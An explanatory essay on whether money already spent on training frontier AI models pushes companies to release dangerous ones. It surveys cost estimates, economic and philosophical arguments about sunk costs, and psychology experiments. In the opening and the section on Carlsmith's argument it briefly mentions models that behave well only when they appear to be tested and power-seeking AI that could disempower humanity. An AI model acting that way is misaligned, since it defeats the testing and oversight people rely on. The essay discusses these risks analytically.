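# Sunk costs and the pressure to release expensive AI models

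## What has been spent by the time a model is finished

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide whether to release a model after they have paid to make it. They pay for computing, staff and earlier research, and the largest companies spend billions of dollars a year on these. Tests before release may show that the model gives useful help with a cyberattack, for instance, or behaves well only when it appears to be under test. The question is then whether the money already spent makes a dangerous model harder to hold back. Economists and psychologists have studied how such sunk costs affect people and firms for decades, mostly in settings far from AI.

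A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the system does its tasks well. The final training run is the computation that produces the model the company considers for release. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from huge quantities of text and other data, and ends with post-training, which shapes how it answers and acts. The finished model is a file that costs very little to store compared with the cost of making it, so the company has several options besides selling it.

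General release means making the model available to the public or to any paying customer. In a limited release, only selected outside users get access, such as security firms or government testers. The company can also use the model internally to write code or run experiments, whether or not outsiders have access. Other options are to delay release for more tests, retrain the model to remove the problem, or scrap it. The company can combine some of these choices, so engineers might work with one copy of a model while colleagues retrain another. Withholding a model therefore means only that the company does not make it generally available. The company may still use it internally every day, with some of the same dangers.

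### Sunk cost, the sunk cost effect and escalation

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot recover. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to favour an option because of what one has already spent on it. Escalation of commitment is a broader term for continuing or adding to a course of action, for any reason, after evidence that it is going badly.

Suppose a company spends $500 million on training a model, finds in tests that the model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and spends another $50 million on retraining that doesn't fix the problem. If nobody can get the $550 million back, it is a sunk cost, but we can't infer from this what the company will do next. If the company releases the model anyway, it has escalated its commitment. The sunk cost effect may explain the release if the people in charge could not accept that $550 million had bought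 nothing. But the executive who approved the project may have wanted to avoid looking foolish, or a lender may have been waiting for revenue. The company may also have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the model's benefits outweighed the danger.

Someone who sees only the release cannot tell these explanations apart. Evidence for the sunk cost effect has to show that people favour an option more when they have spent more on it, even when its future prospects are the same. Escalation is also not always a mistake, since a second round of retraining may be the company's best option even though the first round failed.

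### The price of one training run

Most published figures for the cost of a model cover only the final training run, and most are outsiders' estimates. The standard set comes from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), produced for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending and computing in the industry. It covers 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most computing when it came out. The paper estimates the cost of each by multiplying the hours of chip time by an hourly share of the hardware's price, then adding networking equipment and electricity. The cost of a leading run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The paper projects that, on that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

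Some in the industry thought the date was closer. *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* (Shibu, 2024) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost "more like a billion" dollars. The pace has since picked up. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in November that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year. Computing for leading language models had grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have risen more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work for the money.

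Estimates for particular models are scarcer than estimates of the trend. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. It assumed 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips and priced them first at the going rental rate of roughly two dollars an hour, then by the value that purchased chips would lose during the run, plus power. Both methods gave the same median, but they used the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement is little evidence that the number is right. The inputs came largely from xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

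Grok 4 is well over a year old, and extrapolating a single year's growth at 3.5 times would turn $490 million into about $1.7 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the level of GPT-4 in 2023. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it could easily be missing more expensive runs. Some prominent models have cost much less. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a widely used model of early 2025, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

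"Multi-billion-dollar" therefore fairly describes a leading company's development programme. For a single training run, it is still a projection, though a plausible one for the largest runs of late 2026.

### The research behind the run

By the time a company starts a model's final training run, it has usually spent far more on working out what to run than the run itself will cost. It trains small versions to see which ideas hold up at larger scale, generates artificial training data, and trains whole models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) measured this work's share of computing spending in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They had better evidence for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, because both had disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong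 stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the computation behind each published model and converted it into dollars using assumptions about chip prices and how fully training uses the chips. They compared each year's spending with the models released a quarter later, because companies pay for research some months before release. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Even so, all three companies, which differ in country, size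 and business, spent most of their research computing money on something other than the training runs behind released models.

OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 paid for several models and for research that may have fed into later ones, or into none, so it doesn't show that each model costs ten times its final run. No accounting rule determines how much of it belongs to GPT-4.5, one of the models whose final runs are included in the roughly $500 million. This matters for claims about sunk costs because the pull of past spending presumably depends on which figure the decision-makers have in mind. For the same model, a board that considers the whole programme could be weighing a figure ten times larger than one that considers only the final run.

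Computing is also only part of the total. Cottier and colleagues broke down the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff, including the shares that employees received, accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost, hardware for 47 to 67%, and energy for 2 to 6%. All four models are old, and the balance may have shifted as computing bills grew. More recent figures for staff are hard to get. Epoch AI broke down spending at three companies but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

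Company-wide totals are larger still. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That sum covers the computing that serves paying customers as well as training. How such commitments affect a company's finances is a separate matter from how much it has sunk into any one model.

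### What is gone and what remains

Only part of this money is sunk, meaning that it can't be recovered. Electricity is the clearest example. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed. Chip time is also sunk, whether the company paid a cloud provider for it or used up part of the working life of its own chips. Salaries already paid are sunk too, although the company keeps the benefit of the skills its employees gained for as long as they stay.

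Chips and buildings are only partly a sunk cost, because when a training run ends their owner can train another model, serve customers with an older one, or rent the capacity out. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, almost eighty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The sunk part is the difference between what the owner paid and what the equipment is now worth in its best remaining use. That difference could be large if chip prices fall, but holding back a particular model does not increase it unless the owner has no other work for the machines. Headlines that attach the price of a data centre to a model do not allow for this remaining value, but estimates like those of Cottier and colleagues do, because the only hardware cost they include is the wear during training.

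Data and methods also remain useful after the training run. A company can reuse a cleaned or artificially generated dataset for the next model. If an experiment showed which of two designs works better at scale, researchers can use that result even if the current model never goes on sale, and they can learn from failed experiments what to avoid. Since exploration takes most of the research computing budget, much of the apparent cost of one model may be an investment in its successors.

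That knowledge loses value as it spreads. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor can learn what works at the frontier from publications, rumours, studying a rival's model, or training on its outputs, and could then reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. This kind of copying requires access to the model, so general release exposes some of the value of past research to rivals, while withholding the model protects that value for a time. A company estimating what it would lose by withholding a model ought to count this protection as a benefit.

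The model itself is the last asset. If the company withholds it from the public, its engineers can still use it, and its researchers can study the fault that the tests revealed, retrain the model, or use its outputs to train a safer one. Only scrapping the model gives up all of these uses, and even then the company keeps the data and methods. So if a company has spent $5 billion on research, withholding the resulting model costs it whatever general release would have brought in from then on, not the $5 billion. The sunk part of that money is gone whatever the company decides, and the company still holds much of the rest as assets. The people deciding may not separate the money this way, and a sunk cost effect would be a failure to do so.

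### Where past spending enters the argument about catastrophic risk

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives one of the most detailed arguments that advanced AI could destroy humanity's long-term potential. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before. The first is that such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. The second, which past spending bears on, is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. The third is that it will be much easier to build systems that look attractive to deploy but would seek power in unintended ways than systems that would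 not. The remaining premises run from deployed systems doing great damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six hold at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point when a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence in the real world. This is broader than general release, because a model used only inside a company can also have such influence. Deployment can also happen in stages. His example is GPT-3, which OpenAI first opened to some users and later offered through an interface it controlled.

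In section 5.2 Carlsmith imagines decision-makers with a finished system that would in fact seek power in harmful ways, though they may not know it. They can deploy it, test it further, redesign or retrain it, or scrap the project. What they do depends on how likely they think it is that the system is safe, and on the costs and benefits they see in either case. He lists what might pull them towards deployment:

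- profit
- power, for themselves, their company or their country
- help with social problems, such as curing diseases
- prestige
- the thrill and momentum of scientific progress
- a need, real or perceived, to keep up with a competitor
- the wish to stop someone else from deploying a comparable system first

Carlsmith weighs these against the poor sales of an unreliable product, the legal and reputational damage from a failure, people's fear for themselves and their families, and their concern for everyone else. Past spending is not on the list. He calls the scheme a toy model, so the omission doesn't show that past spending has no influence.

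Money already spent would still differ from nearly everything else on the list, which decision-makers could hope to gain by deploying and would forgo by holding back. That money is gone whether or not they deploy, so it cancels out when they compare deployment with its alternatives. If it influences the decision, it must do so in some other way. It might lead people to give more weight to the benefits of release than they otherwise would. It might also affect their beliefs, so that they read an ambiguous test result as reassuring because the alternative is so unwelcome. Or the spending might have left debts, but those are future payments and belong under profit, which Carlsmith's scheme already includes.

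Two of his entries can be confused with sunk costs. One is scientific momentum, which concerns excitement about a discovery, and a cheap discovery can be as exciting as an expensive one. The other is profit, because people often describe a release as a way to "recoup" the cost of training. The revenue from a release is a real incentive, but its size depends on customers and rivals, and it would be the same if the training had cost half as much.

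Suppose two companies have identical models and test results, and the same customers, rivals and debts. One spent $50 million, because it could copy methods that others had worked out, and the other spent $5 billion. Carlsmith's list gives no reason to expect them to act differently, but the sunk cost effect implies that the company that spent $5 billion is more likely to release its model. In practice, expensive models tend to be more capable and so are expected to bring in more revenue. A record of companies releasing expensive models would therefore fit either explanation.

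Carlsmith's premise about incentives does not depend on the sunk cost effect. Profit and competition could be strong enough without it, and where they are overwhelming, past spending would make no difference. It would matter in closer cases, where future prospects modestly favour withholding the model but the company releases it anyway. Carlsmith argues that nobody will knowingly deploy a system that is plainly useless or out of control, so the danger lies in systems that prove useful and seem to behave well in testing. Worrying results from such a system will often be open to more than one interpretation, so the money already spent could affect which one people prefer.

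## When past spending should affect a decision

Introductory economics textbooks teach that a rational decision-maker ignores sunk costs. The argument for ignoring them in the case of a finished AI model takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let S be the money a company has already spent on the model. Let V be the expected future gain from general release over withholding, leaving serious harm aside, so V includes extra revenue and the benefits to users. Let p be the probability of serious harm that release would add, and L the size of that harm in dollars. Then:

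- Release yields V − pL − S.
- Withholding yields −S.

The difference between them is V − pL. S drops out because the company has spent it either way. That leaves the release condition, under which a company is right to release a model only if the expected future benefits exceed the expected future costs and harms, compared with the best alternative.

Suppose a company has spent $2 billion on a model and expects to earn $3 billion more by releasing it than by withholding it. It also estimates that release adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected harm of $5 billion. Counting the money already spent, release yields −$4 billion and withholding yields −$2 billion, so the company should withhold the model. If it had spent $20 billion, the results would be −$22 billion and −$20 billion, and withholding would still be better by $2 billion. Each percentage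 point of added risk adds $1 billion in expected harm, so the model is worth releasing only if the added risk is below 3 percentage points, whatever the company has already spent.

People can still disagree widely about V, p and L. V is smaller if the company can earn money from a limited release or use the model well internally. Since p is only the risk that release adds, it is smaller if a rival is about to release something similar. L covers harm to everyone, but if the company expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage and keep all of V, it would count $0.5 billion against release instead of $5 billion and expect a profit of $2.5 billion. That would be a strong incentive to release a dangerous model, and it would not depend on the $2 billion already spent.

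The philosopher Robert Bass gives a version of the argument without algebra in *Sunk Costs*. A couple have paid a non-refundable $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, they both feel unwell and would rather be at home. A second couple are on the same road and feel the same way, but they paid no deposit and started out with $100 less. The two couples now have the same money, wishes and prospects, so if the second couple should turn back, the first should too.

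The comparison works only if both couples have the same assets now, and spending often changes what people have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states might convince rivals that they will not exploit a decisive advantage, makes this distinction with an example from the political scientist James Fearon. A state that mobilises its troops pays at once and cannot get the money back, but it now has an army ready to move, which changes what it can expect from a war. Similarly, a company that has built a data centre should ignore what it spent but take into account that it now has the data centre.

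### Past spending as evidence

Some economists think textbooks go too far in advising people to ignore sunk costs. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is often rational to respond to past spending because it carries information, because it affects reputation, or because money and time are limited.

Past spending can give information about how close a project is to success. Suppose engineers know that a training method will need between one and five rounds of work, with each number equally likely, and that each round costs $1 billion. At the start, the next round has a one in five chance of finishing the job. After four rounds without success, the fifth is certain to finish it. A company that has spent $4 billion therefore has a better reason to pay for another round than a company that has spent nothing. But if the engineers believe that the method works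 within two rounds or not at all, spending $2 billion without success is a reason to stop. McAfee and colleagues think that greater investment usually means success is closer. By their reasoning, past spending carries no such information only if the chance of finishing stays exactly constant.

In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a review of the research, the independent writer Gwern Branwen recounts a similar argument among biologists about animals. Robert Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents favour older offspring because they have invested more in them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied that older offspring are worth favouring because they need less care from then on. A 1991 experiment on mice tested the two explanations and found that mothers responded to how much they stood to lose, regardless of what they had already invested. Some mothers had raised eight pups for eight days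 and lost four of them a few hours before a male intruder appeared. They defended the remaining pups no more fiercely than mothers that had only ever raised four, while mothers that still had eight fought harder.

An economist can use past spending to estimate what the next round will cost or achieve and still leave sunk costs out of the calculation, because that estimate concerns the future. It would be a mistake to conclude that because sunk costs have no value, one should never look at the accounts.

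Past spending also matters when it limits a firm's alternatives. A firm that has put most of its budget into one project has less money left to start another. That is a good reason to persist, but it depends on how much money is left, so the firm would have the same reason if it had lost the rest in a fire.

Past spending can also be useful evidence when people have forgotten why they started a project. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) consider investors who remember what they paid for a project but not why they thought it worthwhile. The investors can infer from a high price that they once expected a high return, so continuing may be sensible. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the point to decisions made by other people, who may have thought longer or known more. But Baliga and Ely accept that rational agents without memory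 limits should ignore sunk costs. A company can read the memos and forecasts that led to a training run, so it doesn't need to infer its reasons from the amount it spent. A forecast from before the run also deserves little weight against tests of the finished model, especially if the tests revealed a danger that the forecasters did not consider.

### Reputation and learning

A record of finishing what one starts can be valuable, and one way to build it is to finish projects that no longer look worthwhile. McAfee and colleagues describe partners in a joint venture who each invest more if they trust the others to stay. All of them may do better if each has a reputation for continuing to invest in failing projects. Marriage can work the same way, since a spouse who doubts that the marriage will last puts less into it, which makes it less likely to last.

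A good reputation brings future benefits, so its value belongs in V. Investors, suppliers and customers plan around an AI company's releases, and in the worked example their goodwill would have to be worth more than $2 billion to change the answer. S could affect that value, because investors are more likely to notice when a company shelves a $20 billion model than a $200 million one. But regulators, insurers and cautious customers may prefer a company that holds back dangerous products. A model that caused a disaster would damage the company's reputation with all of these groups.

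Branwen defends persistence on different grounds, doubting that real choices resemble a simple model in which one option returns $10 and the other returns $6. In that model, taking the $6 out of habit is clearly a mistake. In practice, people who drop each project as soon as a more promising one appears may never finish anything, so they never find out what any of their projects was worth. If people are also too optimistic about new projects, reluctance to quit could offset that error. The economist Felix Hoeffler proposed in 2008 that sticking with past choices means giving up some immediate gains but helps people learn faster.

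Learning can't explain every case in which people act on sunk costs. A commenter in *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, raised the economist Richard Thaler's example of someone who goes to a football game in a blizzard because they paid for the ticket. That person would learn just as much if the ticket had been free. Learning by persisting also works best when mistakes do little harm. A company would learn something by releasing a model with a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, but it could learn much of the same more safely through further tests or a limited release.

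Branwen's defence is also mainly about individuals, not large organisations such as AI companies. He finds little evidence that honouring sunk costs does individuals much harm, but thinks it probably is a problem in large organisations, where the people who keep a project going are often spending someone else's money and have their own positions to protect.

### Honouring past effort

Several philosophers have argued that it can be reasonable to honour past effort even when it carries no information. Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), pointed out that the habit can help people who know they have it. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, gives the example of a concert. On Friday you think you should go on Saturday, but suspect you won't feel like it then. You know you hate to waste a ticket, so you buy one in advance to make yourself go. The ticket may also convince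 a doubtful friend that you will be there.

David Ramsay Steele replied in 1996 that this shows only that the habit is useful. It doesn't follow that the money already paid is a reason to go on Saturday. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), the philosopher Ryan Doody limits the argument further by distinguishing people who buy a ticket to make themselves go, whatever they feel like later, from people who buy one as a bet that they will want to go. Doody thinks Britain and France were betting when they funded Concorde, their supersonic airliner, since they presumably wanted it only if it would pay. A company that trains a model is normally betting too. It wants to release the model if it turns out to be useful and safe enough. It hasn't resolved in advance to release a dangerous model, so it has no such resolution to protect from weakness of will.

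Thomas Kelly argued in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) that what we do now can redeem what happened before. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he observes that if other people have made great sacrifices for a worthwhile goal, we might want those sacrifices not to have been in vain. A later success can turn a sacrifice into a contribution, even though it can't change the past. Brian Weatherson noted in Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) that Kelly was defending acts people usually describe as honouring sunk costs, more than honouring sunk costs as such.

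Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, gives the example of Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction. Jerry has two equally good job offers, one helping immigrants and the other helping young people, many of whom have drug problems. He seems to have a reason to choose the young people, because that job would make something good come of his worst years. For Kauppinen, a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing one does from now on can make a noteworthy difference to its value, so Jerry's struggles are not wholly sunk. Kauppinen does think it is irrational to honour a cost that really is sunk, such as the price of a concert ticket. If someone offers you a free ticket to a better concert on the same night, he agrees with the economists that you should take it.

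There can be a reason to redeem past effort, but it depends on achieving something of value. If researchers spent years building a system to help people, releasing it when it is likely to do more harm than good would not redeem their work, but using what they learned to build a safer successor might. Appeals to redemption also become more tempting as losses mount. Supporters of the Vietnam War said that American soldiers must not have died in vain, and Kelly reports that people in the Soviet Union made the same argument about Afghanistan. People can make this argument after losses in any war, so it can't show which wars are worth continuing.

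Doody's own defence is about appearances. Suppose you paid $100 for an opera ticket but would now rather stay at home. If you had found the ticket in the street, you would stay in. Because you bought it, staying in makes it obvious that you would have done better not to buy it. Doody calls this "diachronic misfortune", which means that your series of choices has left you worse off than another series would have. If you go to the opera, you can still tell a believable story in which everything went to plan. People want predictable and successful partners, and often have to judge them by results because they can't see their reasoning. Doody suggests that people have, over time, come to want to hide such misfortunes for its own sake, and that it isn't unreasonable to give some weight to a desire so central to social life.

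This explains why nobody feels pressure to wear a hired raincoat on a sunny day. Everyone can see that it isn't raining, so wearing the coat would hide nothing. Similarly, the pressure to release an AI model should be strongest when the worrying test results are private or ambiguous, because release then lets executives present the project as a success. If the company has published clear evidence of danger, release can't hide that the investment failed.

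One objection to Doody's argument is that a person who goes to the opera to save face is acting to protect their image, not because they spent $100. Similarly, if unused tickets exploded, it would be sensible to go, but only to avoid the explosion. Doody replies that saving face is much more closely tied to the spending, because the spending makes staying at home look like a failure. But he concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money, and that other considerations can outweigh the wish to save face. In the worked example, executives would be weighing that wish against a $2 billion margin in favour of withholding the model, and the harm from release would fall largely on people who gain nothing from the executives' reputation.

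Bass also challenges the economists with the example of promises. A promise is a past event too, so his comparison of the two couples would seem to show that having made a promise is no reason to keep it. Reputation explains why people keep most promises, but not why they would keep one made in secret to someone who then dies. Appealing to your own standing as a promise-keeper doesn't solve this, because someone who drives on to the resort could appeal to their standing as a person who honours sunk costs. Bass concludes that the standard theory of rational choice is incomplete. But a promise, unlike a training bill, gives another person a claim on you. A company's promise to deliver a model to its customers is a reason to release it, whatever the value of S, as a promise to the public to withhold dangerous models is a reason against releasing one.

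A last argument concerns choices where neither option is clearly better. In a paper described by the business school IESE, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie suggest that when people's preferences are incomplete, they can have good reasons to stick with an earlier choice, such as consistency. This could matter if a board thinks it is impossible to weigh revenue against lives. But the board's earlier choice was to train the model. If it always meant to decide on release after seeing the tests, withholding the model is as consistent with that choice as releasing it.

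### What survives once the model is finished

Most arguments for considering past spending concern projects that still need money or work. A finished model needs little more of either before it can go on sale, and there is no further round of training whose chance of success the company could estimate from past spending. Bass suggests that a composer partway through a symphony may have reason to finish it, because the parts are worth more in a complete work. That reason doesn't apply to a finished model, which is already complete even if nobody outside the company uses it.

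Retraining the model to remove a dangerous fault is a new project with an uncertain outcome, and what engineers have already spent on it is evidence of whether further attempts will work. One failed attempt may have shown them what to try next, but five failed attempts by different methods suggest that a sixth will also fail. This evidence bears on whether to pay for more retraining, but it doesn't make the unrepaired model any safer. Repeated failure may even be a reason to raise p.

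Keeping options open can be a reason to continue a project, but once an AI model is finished, it becomes a reason to withhold release. McAfee and colleagues suggest that American utilities may have had good reason to hold on to nuclear plants that looked unprofitable in the 1970s and 1980s. Energy prices varied widely, and restarting a closed reactor is extremely expensive, so closing a plant would have meant giving up the option to run it later. A company that withholds a finished AI model can still release it later if further tests go well, though the delay may cost it revenue. Release is harder to reverse, especially if the company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download.

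What does survive is a point about the model itself. Training runs that use more computing tend to produce more capable models. Someone who knew only that one model had cost $2 billion and another $200 million would expect the first to do more, and should set V higher. They might have to set p higher too, because a model that is better at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Suppose the cost of the run leads the company in the worked example to double its estimate of V to $6 billion. What it should do then depends on p (amounts in billions of dollars, with L at 100):

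| S | V | p | Expected harm, pL | V − pL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5% | 5 | −2 | Withhold |
| 20 | 3 | 5% | 5 | −2 | Withhold |
| 2 or 20 | 6 | 5% | 5 | +1 | Release |
| 2 or 20 | 6 | 10% | 10 | −4 | Withhold |

The extra capability favours release only while p stays below 6%.

For the company that made the model, cost is weak evidence of what the model can do. The bill may include failed experiments and overpriced chips, and some fairly cheap models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, have been widely used. The company can also test the model, and after that the cost is evidence only about abilities the tests might have missed. Some of those could be dangerous, so an unusually high cost may be a reason to test for longer. The evidence is the same whoever paid, so a rival that got the same model for free and knew what the training had cost should draw the same conclusions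 about V and p.

### Why past spending might matter anyway

Showing that past spending should not affect a decision does not show that people ignore it. When the psychologists Arkes and Blumer restated the rule in 1985, they were answering a nuclear executive who was sure that no sensible person would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project.

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) represents the strength of the bias with a single number, λ (lambda). A person with the bias feels that quitting would lose them λ times what they have already spent. In one example, a slot machine pays out $10 one time in three. The first play costs $3 and later plays cost $4, so only the first is worth making. Someone with a λ of one third who loses the first play feels that stopping would lose them $1. Another play loses only 67 cents on average, so they play again.

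In the worked example, a company with this bias would release the model if V − pL were greater than −λS. Since V − pL is −$2 billion, a company that had spent $2 billion would release only if λ were above 1, so losing a dollar already spent would have to feel worse than losing a new one. A company that had spent $20 billion would release if λ were above 0.1. If the bias stays the same as budgets grow, it could lead a company to release an expensive model even if it were too weak to affect the decision about a cheap one.

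Past spending could also affect the decision by changing V. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) describes people who adjust how much they value a goal so that their earlier choices seem justified. If p were 5%, a board that raised V from $3 billion to $6 billion for this reason would meet the release condition on paper. Its calculation would look the same as that of a board that had honestly taken the cost as evidence of capability. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the board would have made the same estimate if someone else had paid for the training.

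Kleinberg and colleagues assume a value for λ rather than measuring it. Algebra can't show whether λ is above zero for the people who run large companies, or whether it shrinks as the sums grow.

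## Does the amount spent change what people and firms do?

The effect of past spending is hard to measure because people who pay more for something usually wanted it more in the first place. Someone willing to pay $200 for an opera ticket would be more likely to attend than someone willing to pay only $20, even if neither cared about the money already spent. A fair test has to vary what people pay without changing who buys.

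### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran such a test at the Ohio University theatre. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the window took part. After they asked, the seller quoted them $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8, following a random order, and explained the discounts as a promotion. Since everyone had decided to buy before hearing the price, the three groups should have been about equally keen on the plays. The researchers left out six people who were buying as couples, because couples would decide together whether to go, and collected colour-coded stubs from the other 54 after each performance.

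Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each on average. Those who had saved $2 used 3.32, and those who had saved $7 used 3.29. Over the last five plays, which began about six months after the purchase, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This famous result is fragile. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price made no significant difference over the whole season. The finding depends on separate comparisons for the first half, which were significant on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. People who paid $13 also didn't attend more often than people who paid $8, although a sunk-cost effect should have made them do so. Perhaps a discount of any size made the plays seem less worth seeing.

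Arkes and Blumer got much larger effects from questionnaires. They asked American college students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was faster and far more economical. The students had to say whether their company should spend the last 10% of its research funds to finish its plane. Other students considered the same rival plane, but their company had not started work on its own. Two more groups judged a company that they were not asked to imagine running.

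| Whose company | Money already spent | Cost still to pay | Students who would invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | $10 million, plane 90% complete | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| The student's own | None | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| The student's own | None | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Someone else's | $10 million, plane 90% complete | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Someone else's | None | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

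Separate groups of students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those told that their company had nearly finished the plane and 34% among those told that it had not begun. Some of the extra optimism may have been reasonable, since a plane that is 90% complete will reach the market sooner.

The gap between 85% and 17% doesn't establish a sunk cost effect, because the two groups were offered different bargains. Students whose company had already spent $10 million could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Students starting from nothing could get a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million. No student was offered the chance to finish another company's $10 million plane for $1 million, which would have separated the effect of past spending from the effect of the bargain.

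Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions shows how easily the effect of a price can be mistaken for the effect of a sunk cost. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan. But when other students imagined that they had won a free choice between the same two trips, 44 of 86 (51%) also chose Michigan. Some students probably assumed that the more expensive trip was better, despite being told that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more.

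The original ski question also gave unstable results. When the researchers gave it to 181 more students to see whether economics courses helped, only a third chose Michigan. The courses made no difference, even for students who had covered sunk costs that term and got the questionnaire from their economics professor in class.

### Losses and waste

Arkes and Blumer took one explanation from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people judge gains and losses. In this theory, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Thaler had used the second idea to explain his example of the football game in a blizzard.

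Suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of pain. Sitting through the storm is as bad as losing $9, so it causes 3 units of pain, and watching the game gives 3 units of pleasure. A fan with a free ticket is therefore indifferent between going and staying home. A fan who paid $16 feels 4 units of pain at home. If that fan goes, the ticket and the storm together are like losing $25, which causes 5 units of pain, and the pleasure of the game reduces this to 2. The fan who paid is better off going because the storm adds only 1 unit to the pain of losing $16, whereas it would cause 3 units on its own.

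In prospect theory, people also give extra weight to losses that are certain. Abandoning the radar-evading plane makes the loss of $10 million certain, while finishing it leaves a small chance of getting the money back.

The theory describes these reactions but doesn't explain what causes them. Arkes and Blumer thought that people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful, and tested the idea with a question about two frozen dinners. You buy one on sale for $3, then invite a friend and have to pay $5 for an identical one. The friend cancels after you have heated both, and you can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one. This is a cleaner test than the plane question because the dinners are the same and the choice affects nothing else. About a quarter of the students responded to what they had paid, a far smaller share than in the plane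 question.

The two explanations imply different things about a finished AI model. If prospect theory is right, a company that feels it is already deep in loss will worry less about a further loss, such as a fine or a lawsuit, and will be more willing to gamble on a general release. If people mostly dislike waste, any use of the model may be enough to make the spending seem worthwhile, including daily use by the company's engineers or a limited release to a few outside customers.

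### Money spent and work nearly finished

Garland (1990) looked at what happens as spending rises in steps. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) summarises the often-cited result as a linear relationship, in which people's willingness to put in more money rose with the share of a project's budget already spent. The sunk cost effect predicts this pattern. But in a project that is going to plan, a company that has spent 70% of the budget has also done about 70% of the work, so Garland's result could reflect either the money spent or the progress made.

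To separate the effect of past spending from the effect of being close to completion, a researcher can describe projects where high spending doesn't go with high progress. One project might have used 90% of its budget and be only a third complete, while another is nearly done after spending very little. People should be keener to continue the first if past spending drives their decision, and the second if they care about how close a project is to completion.

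Conlon and Garland made this kind of comparison in 1993, with a research and development project. The decision to continue investing seemed to depend on information about how complete the project was, not on information about the money spent. They repeated and extended the work in *Too Close to Quit* (1998) with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students. Completion again strongly influenced whether people intended to invest, and they found no sign of the usual sunk cost effect. The results for bank managers are the most relevant here, because their job includes making decisions about other people's projects.

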